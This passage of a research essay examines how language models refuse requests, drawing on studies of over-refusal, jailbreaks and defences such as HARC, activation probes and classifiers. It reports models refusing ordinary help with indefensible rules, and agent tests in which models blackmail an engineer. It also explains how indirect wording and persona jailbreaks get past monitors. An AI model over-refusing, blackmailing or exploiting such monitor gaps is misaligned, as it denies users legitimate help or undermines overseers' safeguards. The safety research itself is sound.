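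Alarming topics alone don't account for over-refusal, though. Jordan took 265 requests that a model had sometimes refused, all for something usable such as instructions or code, and rewrote them to ask for an explanation of the same topic. The models then answered 263 of them every time. The rewriting also changed the wording, but refusals seem to have depended partly on what the answer would provide, as they should under a policy like OpenAI's.

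In other cases the model may assess the request without the relevant fact. *AOR-Bench* (2026) tested models that take spoken requests and found that they over-refused less when a written description of the background accompanied the audio. A model that misses a clue in a recording has misperceived it, but its refusal may still follow sensibly from what it perceived.

### Rules that few people would defend

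*Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) tested refusal with requests for help breaking rules that are hard to defend. In each of the 1,290 cases, which Gemini 3 Pro wrote, a user describes a situation and asks for practical help in evading a rule. The rules come from governments, employers, landlords, religious groups and others. In some cases the authority had no right to make the rule. In others the rule is unjust or absurd, someone is enforcing it unfairly, or the user has an exceptional reason to break it. The controls involve rules that are just, such as a limit on how many people may enter a building.

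Automated checks removed cases in which a reasonable person could defend the supposedly bad rule, as well as cases that required forgery, which a model would have an independent reason to refuse. Two people then reviewed 200 of the finished cases, and each approved 98%. Small differences can still decide whether a case is kept. The instructions for the checks include two similar examples about a ban on satellite dishes and a user with a laptop-sized receiver. They reject one but accept the other, in which the user has no other way to get internet access.

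The researchers gave the cases to 18 model configurations from seven families. GPT-5.4 classified the replies without being told which model had written them. A reply counted as help only if the user could then do what they had asked for help with, so the refusals include long, sympathetic replies that suggested seeing a lawyer or filing a formal complaint.

Models declined 75.4% of the requests about indefensible rules (14,650 of 19,430). A further check marked the cases where helping would require knowledge that is dangerous in other settings, such as how to defeat an alarm. The table shows how often the models helped.

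| | Just rules (controls) | Indefensible rules |
|---|---|---|
| All cases | 4.2% | 24.6% |
| Dangerous knowledge needed | 2.8% | 12.0% |
| No dangerous knowledge needed | 7.1% | 40.4% |

Models still refused 59.6% of the requests about indefensible rules when no dangerous knowledge was involved, so danger explains some of the refusals but not most of them.

The models varied widely in how often they helped. Grok 4 helped with 58.0% of the indefensible rules but also with 33.5% of the just ones, so it was more permissive than the others but not much better at telling the two kinds apart. GPT-5.4 helped with 9.7% of the indefensible rules when it reasoned first and 9.9% when it didn't.

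The overall rates were nearly the same with and without reasoning, but the results varied by the kind of indefensible rule. In the 128 cases in which the authority had no right to make the rule, GPT-5.4 helped with 17.2% after reasoning and 7.0% without it. With the other kinds, it helped slightly less often after reasoning. The increase was from about 9 cases to 22, a small enough number that it could be partly due to chance.

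### Discussing the rule and refusing anyway

In 56.5% of the 14,650 refusals, the model discussed why the rule might not bind the user. Pattison and colleagues conclude that refusal is "decoupled" from the models' capacity for moral reasoning about rules. This looks like the evidence needed to establish the illusion, since the discussion and the refusal appear in the same reply.

If the discussion influenced the outcome, models should help more often when they take up the case against the rule. The published rates are detailed enough to work this out for the indefensible rules:

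| Model | Helped, when it discussed the case against the rule | Helped, when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| All 18 configurations | 26% | 23% |
| Grok 4 | 72% | 52% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 52% | 31% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about a third | about a third |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 8% | 14% |

Overall, models were about as likely to help whether or not they discussed the rule's faults, which supports the view that refusals are decoupled from the models' own assessments. But the results varied widely between models. Grok 4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were about 20 percentage points more likely to help when they discussed the faults, while GPT-5.4 was slightly less likely. These results don't establish that the discussion affects whether a model helps, because the cases that prompt a discussion may differ from the others.

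The 56.5% is also not the share of refusals that went against the model's own assessment, because a reply counted as engaging with the case against the rule even if it ended up siding with the rule. One example given to the judge is a reply about a fence that a housing association banned after the user built it. The reply takes the complaint seriously, then points out that courts have generally upheld such rules. A model that refuses after reaching that conclusion is acting on its own assessment.

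The automated judge also overcounted how often models engaged with the case against the rule. Two people independently classified 200 replies. They agreed closely with the judge on whether the model had helped, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.9 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). On whether the model had engaged with the case against the rule, kappa was only 0.59 for one reviewer and 0.51 for the other. The judge counted replies as engaging when the reviewers did not, so the true share must be lower than 56.5%.

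This correction weakens the claim in *Blind Refusal* that models see a rule is indefensible and refuse anyway, which would make them resemble the viewer of the illusion. It strengthens the claim that models refuse blindly, without considering whether the rule is defensible, because every reply the judge wrongly credited with engagement now counts as a blind refusal. The judge was reliable when it found no engagement, agreeing with the reviewers 96% of the time. On average across the 18 configurations, about 14% of the replies about indefensible rules were refusals that neither examined the rule nor mentioned any separate harm. The share ranged from 0.5% for Nemotron-3 Super to 33.7% for Nemotron-3 Nano. These are cautious estimates of blind refusal, since the judge was also too ready to see a separate harm.

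The models also distinguished good rules from bad ones. When no dangerous knowledge was involved, Gemini 3.1 Pro helped with 64.3% of requests to evade indefensible rules and 4.3% of requests to evade just ones. Claude Opus 4.6 helped with 50.2% and 1.4%. If the models were reacting only to the vocabulary of evasion, they should have treated both groups much alike. However, the two groups of rules came from different stories with different requests, so some of the gap could have come from a sympathetic tone or a less alarming method.

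Refusal and moral judgment seem to share some mechanisms in Llama-3.1-8B but very few in OLMo-3-7B. Reblitz-Richardson removed the refusal direction from OLMo, which ended refusals but left the model's accuracy at moral judgments almost unchanged, at 0.73 compared with 0.75. In Llama, the same operation lowered that accuracy from 0.75 to 0.60, while removing random directions had no such effect. These results show how removing refusal affects moral judgment, but they don't establish whether the models use that judgment when they refuse.

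### A refusal on policy

A model refuses against its own assessment only if it concludes that it should help and then doesn't. It may agree that a rule is unjust and still refuse because it follows a considered policy of not helping people to break rules. Similarly, a locksmith may believe a man who says that a spiteful flatmate has changed the locks, and think he has been treated badly, but still not open the door without proof of address, because she can't check such stories and some callers lie. Her refusal is consistent with her view of what she ought to do, even though she sympathizes with him.

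Such a policy can be reasonable. Let p be the probability that the user's story is true, b the benefit of helping if it is, and c the harm of helping if it isn't. Helping does more good than harm, on average, if

p b > (1 − p) c, which is the same as p > c / (b + c).

If the possible harm is nine times the benefit, the model should help only when it is more than 90% sure the user is telling the truth. At 80% it should decline, even though it thinks the user is probably truthful. If the harm is only a quarter of the benefit, anything above 20% is enough. A sensible policy is therefore looser where mistakes do less harm. The models helped more often when no dangerous knowledge was involved, but declining 59.6% of those requests seems strict when hardly anyone would defend the rules in question. Some of these cases may still have carried other serious risks, such as someone losing their job.

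Pattison and colleagues reproduce two contrasting replies. In one, a youth counsellor wants to delete a record that would reveal a gay teenager to his violent father. Claude Opus 4.6 acknowledges the motive but declines, saying that destroying records may be illegal and that the record might later help protect the boy. It objects to the method, and could do so whatever it thought of the rule. In the other, an official wants to avoid giving asylum seekers' fingerprints to the governments they have fled. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite replies with a stock statement about its safety guidelines and doesn't discuss the danger to the families. Only the first reply reads like a considered policy. Even that is weak evidence of judgment, because models also give plausible reasons when researchers have caused the refusal by adding a direction to the model's activations.

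It also matters whether the model or its developer did the considering. OpenAI's staff might think hard about when a model should help people get around rules, and then train the model to refuse in response to words such as "bypass" and "without them noticing". The refusal would still be a reflex, even though the staff had considered the policy. A model that refuses by reflex would keep refusing when the reason for the policy no longer applied, whereas a model using judgment would help, as the locksmith does once she has seen proof of address.

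### Separating reflex from policy

The existing experiments vary the wrong facts to show whether models refuse against their own assessment. Jordan compared 88 pairs of requests that differed only in who would benefit, the user or other people. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused 76.5% of the self-serving versions and 74.8% of the others, a difference well within chance. Either a reflex or a policy based on what the answer could be used for would produce this result.

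A better test would use situations where the explanations predict different outcomes. Suppose a hotel cleaner asks how to keep something on her trolley without the manager noticing. The request can stay the same word for word while the earlier conversation varies what the thing is and whether a rule forbids it. Another version describes a real breach of the rules in plain words, without mentioning hiding anything.

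| Situation | Reflex to evasive wording | Policy against helping to break rules | Judgment of the particular case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding a cake for the manager's birthday, which no rule forbids | Refuses | Helps | Helps |
| Hiding drinking water in a heatwave, which the hotel forbids | Refuses | Refuses | Helps |
| Hiding unlabelled chemicals, which the hotel forbids | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
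| Plainly asking how to carry the forbidden chemicals | Helps | Refuses | Refuses |

The cake version and the plainly worded request distinguish a reflex from a policy, and the water version distinguishes a policy from a judgment of the rule. Researchers would need many sets like this, with several replies to each version, because the results from a single trigger can fit any of these explanations.

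They would also have to find out what the model thinks it should do. Asking it to describe its policy in general terms is probably not enough. When Jordan had Claude Opus 5 write 40 questions that it would itself refuse, it refused only 9 of them at least once in four attempts. GPT-5.6 sol got 28 of 40 on the same task of writing questions Opus 5 would refuse, after seeing examples of what Opus 5 had refused and answered. The comparison is uneven because Opus 5 had no examples, but it suggests that models have limited insight into their own refusals, which is another of Fodor's marks of a module. It would be better to ask the model about each case, with separate questions about whether the rule deserves to be followed and whether an assistant ought to help.

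To match the illusion, the model should answer those questions in the same conversation, and the user should then repeat the original request unchanged. A model that says it ought to help with the water and then declines again is like a person who has measured the lines and still sees them as unequal. The control is a conversation of the same length about something irrelevant. In Jordan's main experiment, answering one innocuous question first made all nine models less willing, by 4 to 35 percentage points, to give an opinion they sometimes withheld.

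In a final version, the hotel, as the chatbot's developer, could openly change the policy by adding an instruction that staff may ignore any rule that endangers their health. A model that applies a policy should now help with the water but still refuse to help with the chemicals. If it still refuses both, its refusals don't respond to the instruction that should govern them. If it helps with both, the instruction has merely stopped it from refusing.

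## What each answer implies for safeguards

How a developer should fix a failed refusal depends on which explanation is right. Suppose a chatbot tells someone how to gas a neighbour because the person asked in a roundabout way. If the chatbot's refusals respond to wording, it needs training on more kinds of wording. If it assessed the request but misjudged it because of a false story, it needs better evidence or a more cautious policy. If it represented the request as dangerous and answered anyway, the developer has to strengthen the link between its assessments and its refusals.

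Refusal rates don't show which repair a model needs. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) notes that a model may fail to represent a request as harmful, or may represent the harm and fail to act on it. The first fault needs more or better safety data, while the second needs a repair to the process that turns the representation into a refusal. The researchers tried to tell the two faults apart with a probe but withdrew the attempt, partly because their evidence for the probe was only correlational.

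A cruder diagnosis relies on what the model writes. *Compositional Unalignment* (2026), a study of models that take images as well as text, uses one automated judgment to check whether a reply shows awareness of the specific hazard and another to check whether it refuses. For explicit harm, the study counts a reply as safe only if it does both, because a damaged model that refuses without understanding why would otherwise look safe. But a reply can name a hazard that played no part in the refusal, as Gemma's did when researchers made it refuse a question about yoga.

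### Strengthening a reflex

A reflex acts before any harmful text appears and behaves the same way each time, so developers can test it thoroughly. Users can't argue the model out of it, because reasons don't affect it. But a reflex misses any harm that doesn't match its trigger and blocks harmless requests that do.

The 2024 experiments on shallow safety alignment came with a remedy for one of these weaknesses, the tendency to continue a harmful answer once it has begun. Qi and colleagues built 256 training examples in which an answer starts harmfully and then breaks off into a refusal. For a request x, a refusal r and a harmful answer h, the training raises

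log P(r | x, first k tokens of h).

Half the time k was 0, which is ordinary refusal training, and otherwise it was a random number from 1 to 100. After this training, Llama-2-7B-Chat continued a harmful opening of 5 to 40 tokens in 3% to 5% of cases, compared with 42% to 57% before. The training helped less against attacks that add meaningless text to the request, which still succeeded 18% of the time on one test, down from 37%. The quality of the model's ordinary answers hardly changed.

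Zhang and colleagues later tested a Gemma 2 model with the same kind of training on harmful openings of 500 tokens, and it refused only 47% to 61% of the time. The original model almost never refused at that point, but the protection still weakened at lengths well beyond those in the training examples. Fifty steps of training on harmless instructions also cut the model's refusal rate from 90% to 10% with openings of 100 tokens. Recovery training seems to have extended the reflex to more positions in a response without making the model respond to harm wherever it appears.

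Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, got deeper effects by changing the order of the training examples. Each example pairs a safe answer with an unsafe one, and its difficulty depends on which of them the untrained model's own answer resembles:

m = cos(own answer, safe answer) − cos(own answer, unsafe answer)

An example with similarities of 0.8 and 0.3 has an m of 0.5 and is easy, while one with similarities of 0.4 and 0.7 has an m of −0.3 and is hard. Training goes through three stages from easy to hard and introduces examples gradually within each stage. Each later stage starts with the model from the previous one.

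Kumar and colleagues measured depth by comparing the log probability of each token in unsafe answers before and after training. The total reduction was about three times as large with the curriculum as with the same training in random order. Between tokens 20 and 100, the reduction averaged 3.3 with random order and 9.0 with the curriculum. With natural logarithms, a typical unsafe token became about 27 times less likely with random order and about 8,000 times less likely with the curriculum. The average success rate of five kinds of jailbreak fell from 37.4% to 20.9%.

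The curriculum also helped with harms that were rare in the training data. In categories that each made up less than 5% of the examples, the rate of harmful answers fell from 29.7% to 7.5%. In the more common categories, it fell from 16.5% to 4.4%. Both rates fell by roughly three quarters, though Kumar and colleagues emphasise that the drop in percentage points was larger for the rare harms. The trained models were still weaker on harms they had seldom seen, as one would expect if coverage matters. All the main experiments used models of 8 or 9 billion parameters whose earlier safety training had already been removed.

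Some of the weakness of ordinary training may come from its data. Kumar and colleagues checked two popular sets of preference examples and found that 82.2% of the preferred answers in one were unsafe, and 87.2% of the rejected answers in the other were safe. A model can learn little about harm from such pairs, so the researchers removed them before training.

### Training on reasons

If refusals are judgments, they may extend to harms that no developer thought of. But they depend on evidence that users can fake. If a user falsely claims to train hotel staff, a model that reasons well from that claim will help when it shouldn't. A developer can supply facts that users can't fake, for instance by stating in the model's instructions that everyone using the service has signed in as a hotel supervisor. The developer can also make the decision depend less on who is asking, as OpenAI did with safe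 completions.

None of this helps unless training can produce judgments that carry over to new situations. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic studied this in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), using tests in which a model working as an agent can reach its goal unethically, such as by blackmailing an engineer. These tests concern misconduct by the model itself, so the results are only indirect evidence about whether it would refuse a user.

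Kutasov and colleagues first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant never took the unethical option. Its rate of misconduct fell only from 22% to 15%. When more of the training answers included reasoning about ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%. The assistant behaved well in both sets of examples, so the difference probably came from the reasoning.

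The researchers then tried training examples that looked much less like the test. In these, a user describes their own dilemma and the assistant gives thoughtful advice but doesn't have to act. The new examples worked as well as the best earlier set with about a twenty-eighth of the text, and the resulting model also did better on a broader audit of its behaviour. The quality of the advice was crucial. When they left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, the rate of misconduct was 19 times as high.

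Training directly on the tested situation carried over less well to new situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on imitations of the blackmail scenario, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. A trigger would behave the same way, working reliably only on familiar cases.

The better results may not come from better reasoning. Training on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs behaving admirably cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't specifically about blackmail. Claude Sonnet 4 also misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a different name. Perhaps the model had learned what sort of character it is, and that character carried over to new situations. Such a safeguard would cover many unforeseen harms, but an attacker might get around it by assigning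 the model another character.

Lindsey (2026), however, writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the earlier results, since Kutasov and colleagues also found that the most direct training generalised poorly. Some training on reasons does generalise, but a developer can't assume that training on a particular set of reasons will, and has to test the model in situations unlike those in its training.

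### Connecting assessment to refusal

If a model represents a request as harmful and answers anyway, training it to recognise harm better may not change much. Chua and colleagues designed HARC, short for Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling, for this problem. They had found that persona jailbreaks suppress the refusal signal but leave the harm signal in place. HARC trains the model so that both signals are strong whenever a request is harmful. If p_harm and p_ref are the cosine similarities of the activations with the harmfulness direction and the refusal direction, the penalty for a harmful request is

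max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_ref)

where m is the lowest acceptable value. Suppose, with invented numbers, that m is 0.3 and that a jailbroken request has a harm signal of 0.4 and a refusal signal of 0.05. The penalty is 0 + 0.25, so training strengthens refusal and leaves the assessment alone. For harmless requests, the penalty applies to any positive value of either signal. HARC applies the same rule to the first 32 tokens of the answer, because a model sometimes recognises harm only once it has begun to write.

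The table compares HARC with ordinary training on refusals and with representation bending, an earlier method that also changes internal representations. The first figure for each model is the average success rate across four kinds of jailbreak. The second is the share of harmless requests that sound alarming, taken from XSTest, that the model refused.

| | Llama-3.1-8B, jailbreaks | Llama-3.1-8B, harmless refused | Qwen-2.5-7B, jailbreaks | Qwen-2.5-7B, harmless refused |
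|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 43.0% | 10.9% | 63.2% | 9.1% |
| Ordinary refusal training | 15.7% | 23.9% | 25.7% | 33.9% |
| Representation bending | 7.8% | 87.8% | 1.9% | 100% |
| HARC | 9.2% | 3.5% | 13.3% | 2.6% |

Ordinary refusal training is the fairest comparison for HARC because it used the same examples. It stopped many jailbreaks but more than doubled mistaken refusals, as a more sensitive trigger would. HARC stopped more jailbreaks and made fewer mistaken refusals than the original model. This supports the view that these models often had a usable assessment of harm but didn't act on it.

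The formula doesn't strictly require the harm signal to cause the refusal, because a model could satisfy each part separately. Chua and colleagues found better evidence of a link in the activations. After training, the harmfulness and refusal directions became more similar in the layers HARC had targeted and in later layers, so the two signals would tend to rise together.

Coupling refusal to a model's assessment of harm works only if the model recognizes the harm. When a jailbreak disguised the request as code, the harm signal was weak from the start, and HARC reduced the jailbreak's success rate only from 35% to 29% in Llama and from 41.7% to 34% in Qwen. To fix those failures, models need to get better at recognizing disguised harmful requests. *LLM-VA*, by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, describes a similar method that edits the weights directly so that the model's willingness to answer depends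 on its judgment that the request is safe. This method presumably has the same limit.

### Reading the assessment directly

Developers can also leave the model's refusals as they are, monitor its internal assessment, and stop the answer when that assessment indicates harm. The practical case for looking inside the model is growing because, according to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Reading the chain of thought may therefore reveal less than it used to.

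Any-Depth Alignment, by Zhang and colleagues, checks an answer while the model is writing it. It relies on their finding that inserting the marker that opens the assistant's turn can bring refusals back in the middle of an answer. One version inserts the marker at intervals in a copy of the conversation and lets the model write up to 20 more tokens there. If a refusal appears, the real answer stops. The other version applies a linear probe to the activation at the marker, so the model doesn't have to write any extra tokens.

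The first version worked less well in a distilled DeepSeek model than in other models, because the DeepSeek model often didn't refuse even when given a fresh chance. The probe still detected nearly all the harmful answers. The mixed view predicts this combination of good assessment and weak refusal. In Gemma 2 9B, the probe reduced the success rate of four kinds of jailbreak from over 50% to 2%, and it flagged only 0.4% of the harmless requests in XSTest. Each check takes about 25 milliseconds however long the answer is, whereas a separate guard model takes nearly half a second to read a 10,000-token answer. A few harmful words may still reach the user before a check stops the answer.

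Latent Guard, a classifier from Zhao and colleagues, reads the assessment earlier, at the end of the user's request. On Qwen2, it caught about four times as many persuasion jailbreaks as Llama Guard 3 did. It can also identify harmless requests that the model refuses by mistake, so a developer could use it to reduce over-refusal.

Latent Guard did much worse in a test that concentrated on requests a model would answer. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, compared indirect, plain and blunt versions of 647 harmful requests, keeping the aim of each request the same. Gemma 4 31B answered 12 of the blunt versions at least once in eight attempts, and 340 of the indirect ones. It refused the blunt version but answered a softer one for 344 requests. Two automated graders both rated at least one of the answers harmful for 297 of these, so the softer requests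 were not simply milder. Latent Guard missed 261 of the 344 at a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary harmless messages.

This happened because the model's harm signal fell as the wording became less blunt. Measured against ordinary messages, the signal for the 344 requests dropped by an average of 3.8 standard deviations. Latent Guard's threshold was 2.1 standard deviations above an ordinary message, but the requests that the model answered averaged 1.2 to 1.5. The model answered them because it had not recognised the full danger. Its assessment was partly a response to alarming words, and it fails Pylyshyn's condition because it changed with the wording even though the aim of the requests stayed the same.

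Both remedies for the mixed view, connecting the stages and reading the first one directly, should work well against jailbreaks that leave the model's assessment intact, as many persona jailbreaks do, but neither can recover an assessment that the model never made.

### Refusals that no argument should change

Anthropic wants refusals that context can't change for the gravest harms. Its constitution sets hard constraints, such as one against helping to build weapons that could kill large numbers of people, that are meant to hold even against persuasive arguments. These refusals are deliberately meant to be encapsulated, at least from any reasons a user offers for an exception.

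One argument for this starts from the rule that the more harm a false story could do, the surer a model must be of an unverified story before acting on it. If the harm is a million times the benefit, the model must be more than 99.9999% sure. Nothing a user types into a chat could justify such confidence, so considering the user's story can't improve the decision and might make it worse.

Attackers can also keep trying. Suppose a model judges arguments well, so that each misleading argument has only a 1% chance of success. If the attempts are independent, someone who makes 200 of them has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once, since 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87. An honest researcher will usually give one explanation and stop. Openness to argument therefore favours the people most determined to get around the refusal, and some harms are serious enough that even one success is unacceptable.

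A model with a fixed constraint will also refuse some people who have excellent reasons, such as a scientist working on a defence against the weapon the constraint covers. How much this matters depends on how narrowly Anthropic defines the constraint. The constraint may also be wrong or become outdated, and a model that can't act on a good argument against it will keep following it until Anthropic changes it. These drawbacks seem acceptable for mass-casualty weapons but not for questions about household cleaning products, where a mistaken refusal can lead to an accident.

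The model needs judgment to recognise which requests a constraint covers. It should use everything it knows to do this, because otherwise someone could divide a dangerous project into innocent-looking questions. Once it recognises the danger, it should refuse whatever reasons the user gives for an exception. But it is hard to say which information the model should ignore, because the same sentence can be both evidence about the request and an argument for granting it. "This is for a vaccine" is an example. If that claim is false and changes the model's view of what the user is asking for, the model could give help that the constraint forbids without ever deciding to break it.

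Writing a constraint into a constitution does not guarantee that the trained model will follow it rigidly. Many jailbreaks also contain no argument to resist. Llama-3.1-8B almost stopped refusing dangerous questions when the user demanded a one-letter answer, and resistance to persuasion would not have prevented that. Developers have to test for such failures separately from persuasion.

### Classifiers outside the model

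A separate classifier can provide a rigid safeguard without changes to the model. It reads the request, the answer or both, and blocks what it labels dangerous. A developer can use one without knowing whether the model's refusals are reflexes, judgments or the product of two linked stages, because the classifier works the same way in each case. A prompt that draws the model into another character doesn't necessarily affect the classifier, which doesn't play a character or try to help the user.

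Developers can also test a classifier on its own. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a goal of building an internal method that finds ways around the company's chemical and biological weapons classifiers at least as well as all its bug bounty participants combined. Anthropic reports that it met the goal in October 2026, after comparing an automated system with bounties on its biological weapons classifiers. This test didn't require a theory of how Claude refuses requests.

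However, classifiers are vulnerable to changes in wording, like the models they protect. The table shows how often seven monitors flagged the indirect versions of Karne's requests. The first four are separate classifiers that read the request's text, and the last three read the activations of Gemma 4 31B.

| Monitor | Flagged, of requests the model refused | Flagged, of requests the model answered |
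|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 26% | 4% |
| Qwen3Guard | 55% | 26% |
| WildGuard | 63% | 47% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 63% | 55% |
| Linear probe | 67% | 21% |
| Attention probe | 71% | 22% |
| Latent Guard | 66% | 24% |

Every monitor was better at catching the requests that the model would have refused anyway. Suppose a model answers 10% of harmful requests and a monitor misses 10%. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 1% of harmful requests get past both. But if the monitor misses 60% of the requests that the model answers, 6% get past both, even though each safeguard still fails on only 10% of harmful requests overall. Combining monitors barely helped in Karne's tests, because they too tended to miss the same requests.

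Karne confirmed the role of wording by changing Qwen3Guard's activations without changing the text. Adding the average difference between blunt and indirect requests made the classifier flag 100% of the answered requests, up from 26%. The same difference computed from harmless requests had nearly as large an effect. The classifier was therefore responding to bluntness whether or not a request was harmful, rather like the reflex it was supposed to back up.

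Training can greatly reduce this weakness. When Karne trained Qwen3Guard on harmful and harmless requests at every level of bluntness, it caught 89% of the requests that the model answered, up from 24%. The choice of harmless examples mattered, though. When Karne used a common remedy for false alarms, adding harmless requests that merely sound dangerous, the classifier learned to discount indirect wording and lost all its gains on other test sets.

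The text classifiers in these tests were given only the request. A classifier that is also given the answer has more information, because an answer to an indirect question may state what the question left implicit. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, Llama Guard 4 flagged 91% to 95% of conversations that already contained 500 tokens of a harmful answer. But it also flagged 13% of the questions in a standard test of general knowledge, so a company that relied on it would block many harmless requests.

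### When anyone can download the weights

Most of these safeguards assume that the developer runs the model. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone can run the model without the classifier, switch off the probe, or retrain the model until it stops refusing. Qi and colleagues found that recovery training made refusals somewhat more durable, but that training on harmful examples could still remove them. Chua and colleagues report that someone with the weights can undo HARC with about 160 harmful examples. HARC changes the model narrowly to preserve its other abilities, and they think this narrowness also makes the change easier to reverse.

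A refusal that depends on judgment may be harder to remove without damaging the model's other abilities. Deleting the refusal direction damaged those abilities more in reasoning models than in models that answer without reasoning. This damage might discourage some misuse, but a weakened model can still be dangerous, and retraining might remove its refusals with less damage.

A model's internal assessment of harm survives retraining better than its refusals do, as Zhao and colleagues found when they trained models to accept harmful requests. The probe in Any-Depth Alignment still caught about 90% of harmful answers in Gemma 2, and nearly all in Llama 2, after training meant to remove the models' safeguards. A company that hosts models its customers have modified could use such a probe, because it controls the computers the models run on.

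Companies that let customers fine-tune a model without giving them the weights can also penalise changes to the first few tokens of its answers. This helps preserve refusals, which even harmless training can weaken. In experiments by Qi and colleagues, training Llama-2-7B-Chat to summarise conversations raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 23.4%. With the penalty, the rate rose only to 3.2%, and the model learned to summarise almost as well. The company can impose the penalty because it runs the training, but someone training a downloaded copy can leave it out. A developer that publishes its weights therefore has to depend more on keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model.
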